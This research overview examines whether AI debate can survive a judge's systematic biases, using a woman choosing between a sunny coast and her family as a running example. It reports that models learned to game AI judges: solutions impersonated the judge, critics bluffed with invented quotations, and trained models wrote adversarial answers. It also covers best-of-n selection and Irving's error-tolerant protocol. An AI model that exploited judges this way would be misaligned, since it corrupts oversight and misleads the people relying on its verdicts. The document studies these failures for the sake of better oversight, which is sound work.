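Debaters trained against a biased judge may not learn to exploit its bias, because the arguments that would do so may be too rare for training to find, or honest arguments may work better. Early results were encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges answered reading comprehension questions more accurately after the debaters had trained to win.

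Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the usual way of training on AI feedback, in which a model produces an answer and an AI judge's approval is the reward. The danger is reward hacking, where a model learns to earn approval without getting better at the task. They set aside the correct answers to the maths problems to check for this. In the debate condition, the judge also read a critic's objections. They rewarded a third model directly for correct answers to estimate the best possible result.

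| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge's approval after reading a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on correct answers, but its effect on later training may matter more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and developers who lacked the correct answers could not have known when to stop. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and the judge's assessments had become much shorter and more superficial. The impersonation didn't develop when a critic was present.

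The critics learned mainly to point out steps that a solution really had skipped, which convinced the judge. They also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, but this seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. So on these problems, honest criticism usually worked better than dishonest criticism. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore those instructions, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

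This changed when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critics then learned to bluff, such as by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for part of the damage. Whether the training method produced mostly honest critics or dishonest ones therefore depended on whether the judge could check their claims. Even an intelligent judge may be in the same position as the weakened one when it weighs sunshine against lunches, because there is nothing to check.

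Wells and others ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections. These results are compatible because a correct solution may still be easier to defend than a wrong one, even if the judge sometimes accepts false objections. The solver can therefore benefit from being right while the judge's verdicts get worse.

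### Choosing the answer that is easiest to defend

On a welfare question, the easiest answer to defend may not be the right one. If the judge gives too much weight to sunshine, a model that can choose its answer will win more often by recommending the coast. Training could then change the model's recommendation as well as its arguments, and the woman might simply be told to move.

This might not take much training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studies a cheap substitute called best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and keeps the one the judge likes best. Suppose that a tenth of a model's draft speeches dwell on the sunshine and that the judge likes all of those better than the rest. The chance that the selected speech is one of them is

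1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 10% for one draft, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

In Arcadia Alignment's experiment with ten programming problems, selecting the answers that a weak judge liked best lowered accuracy. This stopped when the judge also read a critic's objections, and using the most effective of several objections made no clear difference compared with using typical ones. If welfare questions work the same way, the judge may benefit from any competent opponent, even one not trained to win. On formal mathematical proofs, however, letting the solver reply to the critic raised the solver's win rate and lowered its accuracy.

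This kind of selection works on one question at a time, but a model in training can learn a tactic on one question and use it on another. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while each kind of maths problem needs its own skills. The weather speech would fit this pattern because a debater could use it for any choice between a sunny place and a grey one, and a similar speech would work for a larger house or a higher salary.

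An honest opponent may have more to learn. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train one critic to judge solutions and another to convince the judge of the right verdict. The first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly. So a debater might know that the woman should stay near her family and still struggle to persuade a judge who has already pictured her in the sun.

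### Training without an answer key

In all of these training experiments, researchers could look up the right answer and see when debaters were exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer, judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only seems plausible. They list value judgments among the tasks where results may differ. Nobody appears to have trained debaters on questions about people's welfare.

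*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer, although it doesn't involve debate. The researchers trained models on tasks without checkable answers and used a more capable AI judge as a substitute for the truth. Models trained against judges that reason before deciding got high scores from the more capable judge by learning to write adversarial answers, which exploit judges' weaknesses. These answers also did well on a widely used public benchmark and with strong judges such as GPT-4.1.

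A welfare debate could go wrong in the same way. If developers checked their debaters with a better AI judge that had also been trained on what people write about lives, that judge might give the weather speech just as much weight. The debaters would then appear to have improved when they had only become better at describing the weather.

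## Correcting the judge and changing the protocol

Developers could respond to the weather speech by helping the judge think about the rest of the woman's life, or by changing the rules so that the verdict depends less on what the judge is thinking about at the time. Psychologists have tested several exercises that might help a judge, mostly on people who were forecasting their own happiness or imagining an illness. The rule changes are mostly untested. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied the study of biased judgment to the feedback people give on open-ended text.

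### Picturing an ordinary day

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 88 football fans at two universities in Virginia how happy they would be after their team won or lost a game that was a month or two away. About half of them first filled in a "diary" that seemed to belong to a different study and never mentioned football. They estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as classes and meals, on a particular day soon after the game, then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each hour of that day.

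Fans who completed the diary predicted just as strong a reaction on the day of the game, but expected it to fade faster over the next three days. In a later study, 27 students made the same predictions and also reported how happy they were the day after the game, which their team won. The table shows the change from each group's usual happiness on a nine-point scale.

| | Predicted change after a win | Reported change |
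|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 |

The diary group's predictions were therefore about 0.6 points too high, compared with about 1.6 for the others. With so few students, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10). The diary group also started happier, which left them less room on the scale to predict an improvement. That can't fully explain the difference, because they also predicted lower happiness in absolute terms (about 7.5, compared with 8.1).

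Two further experiments suggested why the diary works. People who have thought about their other activities expect those activities to distract them from the event. So a judge may need to realise that on the coast the woman would spend most of the day thinking about something other than the sun, and not just remember that she has grandchildren.

A debate judge could work out, hour by hour, how the woman would spend an ordinary Tuesday in February in each town. But the judge knows too little about her to do this alone, and the debater for the coast has an incentive to describe a Tuesday of walks on the seafront and coffee outdoors. It would be safer to ask the woman how she spent her last few Tuesdays and to ask people her age on the coast how they spent theirs. Nobody appears to have tried this in a debate.

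### Going through the parts of a life

A quicker exercise is to ask the judge to consider each area of the woman's life in turn, but the evidence for this is discouraging. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001), in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, had members of the public rate the quality of life of someone with paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness. They also had them consider how the condition would affect many areas of life. If participants had been focusing too much on the disability, their ratings should have risen afterwards. Across three experiments and ten versions of the questionnaire, ratings rose significantly in only one case, and the increase was small.

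Ubel and colleagues could not establish that a focusing illusion contributes much to the disagreement between patients and the public, but their exercise may have been at fault. It asked people to consider how a disability would affect separate areas of life. According to Walsh (2009), in *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*, predictions became more extreme afterward because considering each area "refocused" people on the disability. For example, someone asked how blindness would affect their work, hobbies and marriage has to think about blindness each time.

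Ayton, Pott and Elwakili had more success in 2007, when they asked people to consider a day in the life of someone with HIV and the predictions became less extreme. *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* adds that a diary worked better in those experiments than a weaker exercise. But when Walsh tried existing exercises, including a diary, on other chronic conditions, they did not reduce the bias. A new exercise that encouraged people to consider the event's emotional impact did moderate their predictions. The diary may help with predictions about a football game but do little for predictions about an event that changes a person's whole life, and moving away from one's family is closer to the second.

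A debater could easily exploit the exercise that Ubel and colleagues used. The debater arguing for the coast would go through the woman's health, friendships, hobbies and sleep, and explain how the sunshine would improve each of them. The speech would look thorough, but it would make the judge think about the weather four times. An honest opponent could unintentionally do the same by explaining, for each part of her life, why the sunshine won't help.

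### Thinking about getting used to things

*Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) compared defocusing with an exercise about adaptation. In the exercise, people recalled an upsetting event from their past and considered how their feelings about it had changed. They then gave higher ratings to the quality of life of someone with paraplegia, whereas defocusing did not raise the ratings. Ubel and colleagues concluded that the public's pessimism about disability comes more from overlooking adaptation than from a focusing illusion.

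Later results depend on what people had to judge. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2005), 359 people compared programmes that would save the lives of healthy people with programmes that would save people with paraplegia. A similar exercise raised the value they placed on saving people with paraplegia. It also brought the values for people who already had the condition and people who would newly acquire it to within 2% of each other.

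In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, the same researchers (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2008) then tried the exercise on a larger group, asking 1,117 people how much they would give up to avoid four chronic conditions. The exercise made no difference to their answers. The researchers speculate that it changes how people think a condition would feel but not what they would sacrifice to avoid it. If so, its effect on a debate judge would depend on the standard of welfare the judge used. It might change the verdict of a judge who was predicting the woman's mood, but not of one who was asking what she would give up to see her grandchildren.

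More specific information may have a greater effect. McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010), in *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, interviewed 200 people in South Yorkshire about three levels of rheumatoid arthritis. Participants said how many years of full health would be as good as 25 years with the condition. If the answer is *t* years, the value of living with arthritis is

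*t* / 25

so someone who would accept 20 healthy years instead gives it a value of 0.8. Half the participants gave their answers, listened to recordings of three patients, and then answered again. Their values rose for most of the conditions. The other half heard the recordings before answering at all, and their first answers were similar to the first group's second answers. So people probably weren't raising their values just to please the interviewer.

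One of the patients swam five mornings a week and had worked up to a mile. The recordings came from a website that supports patients, and McTaggart Cowan and colleagues warn that they may have been too positive. Debaters would also use one-sided recordings. The debater for the coast could play a recording of a cheerful widow who hardly misses her family, and the opponent could play one of a widow who cries every Sunday.

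An adaptation exercise is also unfair if it covers only one side. The woman might get used to the sunshine as well as to living far from her grandchildren. Each debater would want the judge to consider adaptation only for the other side's case, so the rules would have to apply the exercise to both.

### Warnings, checklists and training

A warning is the easiest correction, but like the one at the end of Schkade and Kahneman's article, it can't identify which claims the judge should discount. The detective experiment gives little reason to expect a warning to help, because people who correctly spotted the rhetoric were no more accurate than the others. Courts have a similar problem with inadmissible evidence. In an experiment by Landsman and Rakos, telling judges and jurors to disregard it had no effect.

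A debater could also exploit the warning. If the judge has learned to discount whatever a debater emphasises, the debater arguing for the coast can praise the woman's grandchildren at length so that the judge gives them less weight.

One untested proposal is to add a third AI model that scores each claim for its risk of exploiting a bias, then blocks risky claims or attaches a warning to them. The model would have to distinguish vivid passages that mislead from vivid passages that are accurate. For example, it might flag a description of the grandchildren at the window as well as a description of the sun.

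Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, propose checklists for judges in court. In their account, judges begin with a snap judgment that is surprisingly accurate but sometimes wrong. A checklist gives them an occasion to examine it before they rule. For the woman's case, it might ask:

- Who would she see in an ordinary week in each town?
- What would have changed by the third year?
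- What has neither debater mentioned?

Guthrie and colleagues wrote about law, and no experiment described here has tested whether a checklist reduces a focusing illusion. A debater who knew the questions could answer each in one sentence and spend the rest of the speech on a single factor, such as the weather. The judge would tick every item and perhaps become more confident, as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did when they checked an AI's answers.

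Training might work better if it includes feedback, because experience alone doesn't seem to teach people much about their feelings. Ayton, Pott and Elwakili asked people taking a driving test how long they would be upset if they failed. Those who failed got over it sooner than they had expected, and people who had failed more often were no better at predicting this. A debate judge could practise on groups whose life satisfaction researchers have already measured, and see the right answer after each verdict. Nobody knows yet whether this would help. A judge who has learned the right weights for climate and income may still be easy to mislead about something the training left out, and debaters would have an incentive to find it.

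### Fixing the aspects and their weights in advance

The rules could also stop debaters from choosing the list of aspects. Before reading any speeches, the judge would receive a standard list and divide 100 points among its items. After the debate, the judge would score each town from 0 to 10 on every item, and a formula would combine the results:

*V* = Σₖ *wₖ* *sₖ* / Σₖ *wₖ*

*wₖ* is the number of points for aspect *k*, and *sₖ* is the town's score on it. Nobody appears to have tested this in a debate. It might help because the weights people state may be better than those implied by their predictions, as they seemed to be for climate in the California study.

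With invented numbers, the woman's case might look like this.

| Aspect | Points | Coast's score | Staying's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Family | 35 | 3 | 8 |
| Medical care | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Friends and neighbours | 25 | 4 | 7 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.05** | **6.55** |

A brilliant speech about the weather might persuade the judge to give the coast's climate a 10, but this would raise the coast's average by only 0.2. If no scores changed, the speech could change the verdict only by making the judge raise climate from 20 points to more than 45, which the rules forbid.

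A debater would then gain more from controlling the list. If "sunshine", "warmth" and "time outdoors" replaced "climate" on the list, and the judge gave each of them 20 points, the coast would win by about 6.2 to 5.5. So the designers have to decide how finely to divide the aspects before they know which answer the division would favor.

The weights also have to reflect how much the two towns differ. Climate deserves few points if one town gets slightly more sun than the other, and more if one is dark all winter. A judge who sets the points without knowing the difference is guessing, but studying it first means comparing the climates, which may be enough to make climate seem more important. One untested compromise is to tell the judge the size of every difference in the same plain format, without revealing which town is better on which aspect.

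Any examples that help the judge use the scale also need to stay the same, whatever the debaters argue. *It must be awful for them* reports that people rated mild and severe lung disease further apart when they also saw other cases showing how severe the disease could be. A debater who could add a sunless Arctic village to the examples might change the score the judge gives a grey northern town.

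People may not follow preferences they have stated in advance. In one experiment on surgery, people chose between an operation that risked complications and one that avoided them but carried a higher risk of death. Even after stating whether they preferred living with each complication to dying, 49% chose the operation without complications. This is a reason to let the formula decide instead of asking the judge to keep the weights in mind. But the formula will repeat any mistake in the weights, even when there are good arguments against those weights.

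Sometimes what matters most to a person, such as a dying sister, won't be on a standard list. The rules could let each debater propose one missing item and have the judge reassign the 100 points without knowing who proposed it. Debaters could also abuse this, because adding an item draws attention to it. When Gregory and Winter gave lost enjoyment of life its own line on a verdict form, people awarded more money in total. Keeping the total fixed at 100 points might not prevent the distortion, but it would limit it, since any points for a trivial item would have to come from the others.

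AI judges make a stricter version possible. One copy of the judge could set the weights without seeing the debate, and separate copies could score each aspect after reading only the passages about it. A person can't forget the weather speech after reading it, but none of these copies would have read it as a whole. If the first copy exaggerates the importance of education or unemployment, though, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues' models did, the rest of the procedure won't correct the error.

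### Reports from people who live the life

The judge could look at what people who moved to the coast have reported instead of imagining life there. Gilbert and others tested this idea with speed dates, in an experiment that Walsh describes. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a date with a particular man. They were more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had his photograph and profile, although they expected the opposite.

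Walsh applied the method to illness and found that people erred less when they were told how happy patients were. This information helped less when people also read a description of the illness, and a debate consists almost entirely of descriptions. The judge might therefore do best to see the reports and record a prediction before the speeches begin. Nobody appears to have tested that order in a debate.

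One objection is that people who are ill may use the scale differently. Someone with lung disease might call life "good" by comparison with other patients. Lacey and others tested this by having patients with emphysema and healthy people rate many circumstances, including diabetes and a nasty boss. The patients rated lung disease higher than the healthy people did, but the two groups agreed about everything else. If the patients had been using the scale more generously, they should have rated the other circumstances higher too.

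The reports should also include moods that people recorded at the time, because someone looking back over several months might misremember how they felt. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), dialysis patients recorded their moods during their everyday lives, and these were mostly positive. Healthy people had imagined that their own moods on dialysis would be negative.

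If debaters choose the reports, they will choose the happiest or saddest ones. The rules could instead require a random sample, or show the judge how many people gave each answer. A single average would hide whether most people like the coast while a few are miserable there. Walsh found that encouraging people to think about how widely patients' well-being varies also made their predictions less biased, perhaps because they had been imagining an extreme case.

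Even a random sample of coastal residents can mislead, because it leaves out people who hated the coast and moved home again. The sample has to be drawn from everyone who moved. It also has to include people like the woman, because a survey of couples in their sixties who retired to the coast together is weak evidence about someone who would move there alone.

### Speaking order and mixed juries

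If half the judges heard the debater for the coast first and half heard that debater second, neither side would gain from its place in the order. But balancing the order would not remove a focusing illusion, just as reversing the order would not reveal one.

Choosing a more varied jury could do more, provided that its members don't all make the same mistake. Walsh cites research by Lam and others, who did not find the illusion in collectivist cultures. This suggests that people there think more about surrounding circumstances without prompting. Experience may also help a little. In Walsh's studies, people with a chronic condition still exaggerated the effects of other conditions, but less than healthy people did. A jury for the woman's case might therefore include someone who has moved away from their family and someone from a sunny town.

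No experiment described here has tested such a jury in a debate. A debater in training would probably learn which arguments persuade the largest group of jurors, so the minority who saw through the weather speech would be outvoted more often.

### Irving's error-tolerant protocol

Geoffrey Irving's May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a protocol meant for cases where the judge makes some systematic mistakes and nobody knows where they are.

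One debater, Alice, defends a statement such as "she should stay near her family". The other, Bob, tries to defeat it. The debate breaks the statement into smaller questions, and a human judge answers the ones at the end. Bob then gets an extra power:

1. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions as ones on which the judge may be wrong.
2. The rule can mark only a small fraction of questions drawn from a distribution μ, so that Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε.
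3. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument still works.

Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. If Alice's statement is false, Bob can correct the answers that the judge gets wrong, and her argument fails. If her statement is true, Bob can sabotage her by replacing right answers with wrong ones, so she needs an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of answers. She might argue both from the woman's own priorities and from reports by people who moved away from their families, with either argument being enough on its own. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when such a robust argument exists.

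Bob's rule covers every possible question, so it is too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever someone needs to know whether the rule marks a question, they ask Cliff, then reset him so that he can't adapt his answers to earlier ones. To check that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions, they test him on a random sample from μ.

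This makes Cliff's job very hard, because he has to anticipate before the debate starts which answers will matter. Irving suggests building him up gradually as the debate proceeds, but is not sure how to do this, since different branches of the argument can ask overlapping questions. It is also unclear how well the protocol works when the debaters have limited ability.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Checking the judge's error rate would require comparing the judge's answers with the right ones, which nobody has for many of the questions that matter. Irving replied that more resources, such as extra time for a team of experts, can sometimes produce better answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε, provided that you know μ, which is itself difficult. He also suggested an option he conceded "isn't amazing", which was to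 choose ε by what the system can tolerate. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little.

The first reply works if experts make fewer mistakes of the relevant kind, but it isn't obvious that they are less prone to focusing illusions. A team that spends a week on the woman's climate may exaggerate its importance more than someone who thinks about it for a minute, as Sunstein expects of jurors who hear about a man's fingers all week. If the experts and the ordinary judge exaggerate it equally, their answers will agree and the estimated error rate will be too low. The second reply avoids the measurement but doesn't answer the objection. It finds the largest ε at which the system remains useful, but the judge's real error rate may be higher than that.

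Another difficulty raised in the same exchange is that Bob may be able to mark every question relevant to the debate. Suppose the judge were a perfect oracle for whether computer programs eventually stop, and the debate were about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark them all. Alice could then win only if she could prove the answer without the oracle. Similarly, if μ covers all the questions people ask about their lives, far less than 1% of them are about one woman in a northern town, so Bob could rewrite every answer about her. Making him choose his rule before he learns the topic would help, but he could still mark many of the general questions about family that her case depends on.

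A shared illusion creates a different problem, because it can affect more questions than the protocol allows for. Suppose the illusion makes the judge wrong on 40 of 1,000 typical questions about welfare, all 40 of them comparisons between something vivid and something ordinary. If ε is 1%, Bob can mark only ten. Alice knows which ones Cliff will mark, so a dishonest Alice can build her argument for the coast on the other 30. If ε is 4%, an honest Bob can correct all 40, but a dishonest Bob can make 40 right answers wrong, possibly including every comparison that an honest argument for staying needs.

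In that case, the protocol may approve neither "she should move" nor "she should stay". This is better than recommending the wrong town, but it doesn't help her decide. Juries work best when their members' mistakes are independent, and the protocol works best when the judge's mistakes are rare. A focusing illusion that most people share could violate both conditions.

### When a debater calls a real harm an illusion

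Most of these corrections reduce the effect that a judge expects a change to have. That is appropriate for a football game, which hardly affected anyone's happiness two days later, but dangerous when the change does lasting harm. The debater for the coast might say that the judge is only upset about the grandchildren because the opponent keeps mentioning them, and that in two years the woman will barely notice.

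Suppose that an exercise cuts every forecast by 60%, so a judge who predicted a loss of *F* now predicts 0.4*F*. If the true loss *T* is smaller than *F*, the new forecast is closer to the truth only when

*T* < 0.7*F*

This can easily go wrong with disability, because people recover only about 30–50% of the well-being they lose, as Oswald and Powdthavee estimated in *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2007). A judge who overlooks adaptation completely would expect the initial loss to last. If people recover 50%, the exercise reduces that judge's error from 50% of the initial loss to 10%. If they recover 30%, the error stays at 30%, but the judge goes from overestimating the lasting loss to underestimating it. In that case, a judge who had already allowed for some adaptation would end up less accurate than before.

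Looking only at where people end up can also hide part of the harm, as Swedloff and Huang objected in the debate about damages. Stolk and van Nooten (2005) argue in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome* that valuations of illness should reflect how people adapt as well as the outcome.

How the woman adapts may matter as much as how long it takes. *Adaptation and illness severity* notes that adaptation changes a person's attitude to a new circumstance or way of handling it, but not the circumstance itself. It cites a list of forms of adaptation that includes denying that anything is wrong. A survey could record the same satisfaction whether the woman became content because she had made close friends or because she had stopped expecting anyone to visit.

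This argument can be misused too. When Peter Ubel presented evidence to a health institution that people with chronic illnesses are largely happy, one of its leaders replied that he had shown how deeply in denial they are. If the judge accepts that reply whenever it suits one side, no report from anyone living the life in question could count as evidence.

A possible safeguard is to require the same evidence from both sides. Whether a debater calls a harm an illusion or calls it lasting, they would have to show how people in that situation felt several years later. If neither side has such evidence, the judge would give the harm the same weight as before the debate. Nobody has tested this rule either, and it would favour whichever circumstances researchers have studied most. There are good long-term data on disability and unemployment, but a debater would struggle to find a survey of older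 women who moved away from their grandchildren to live somewhere sunnier.
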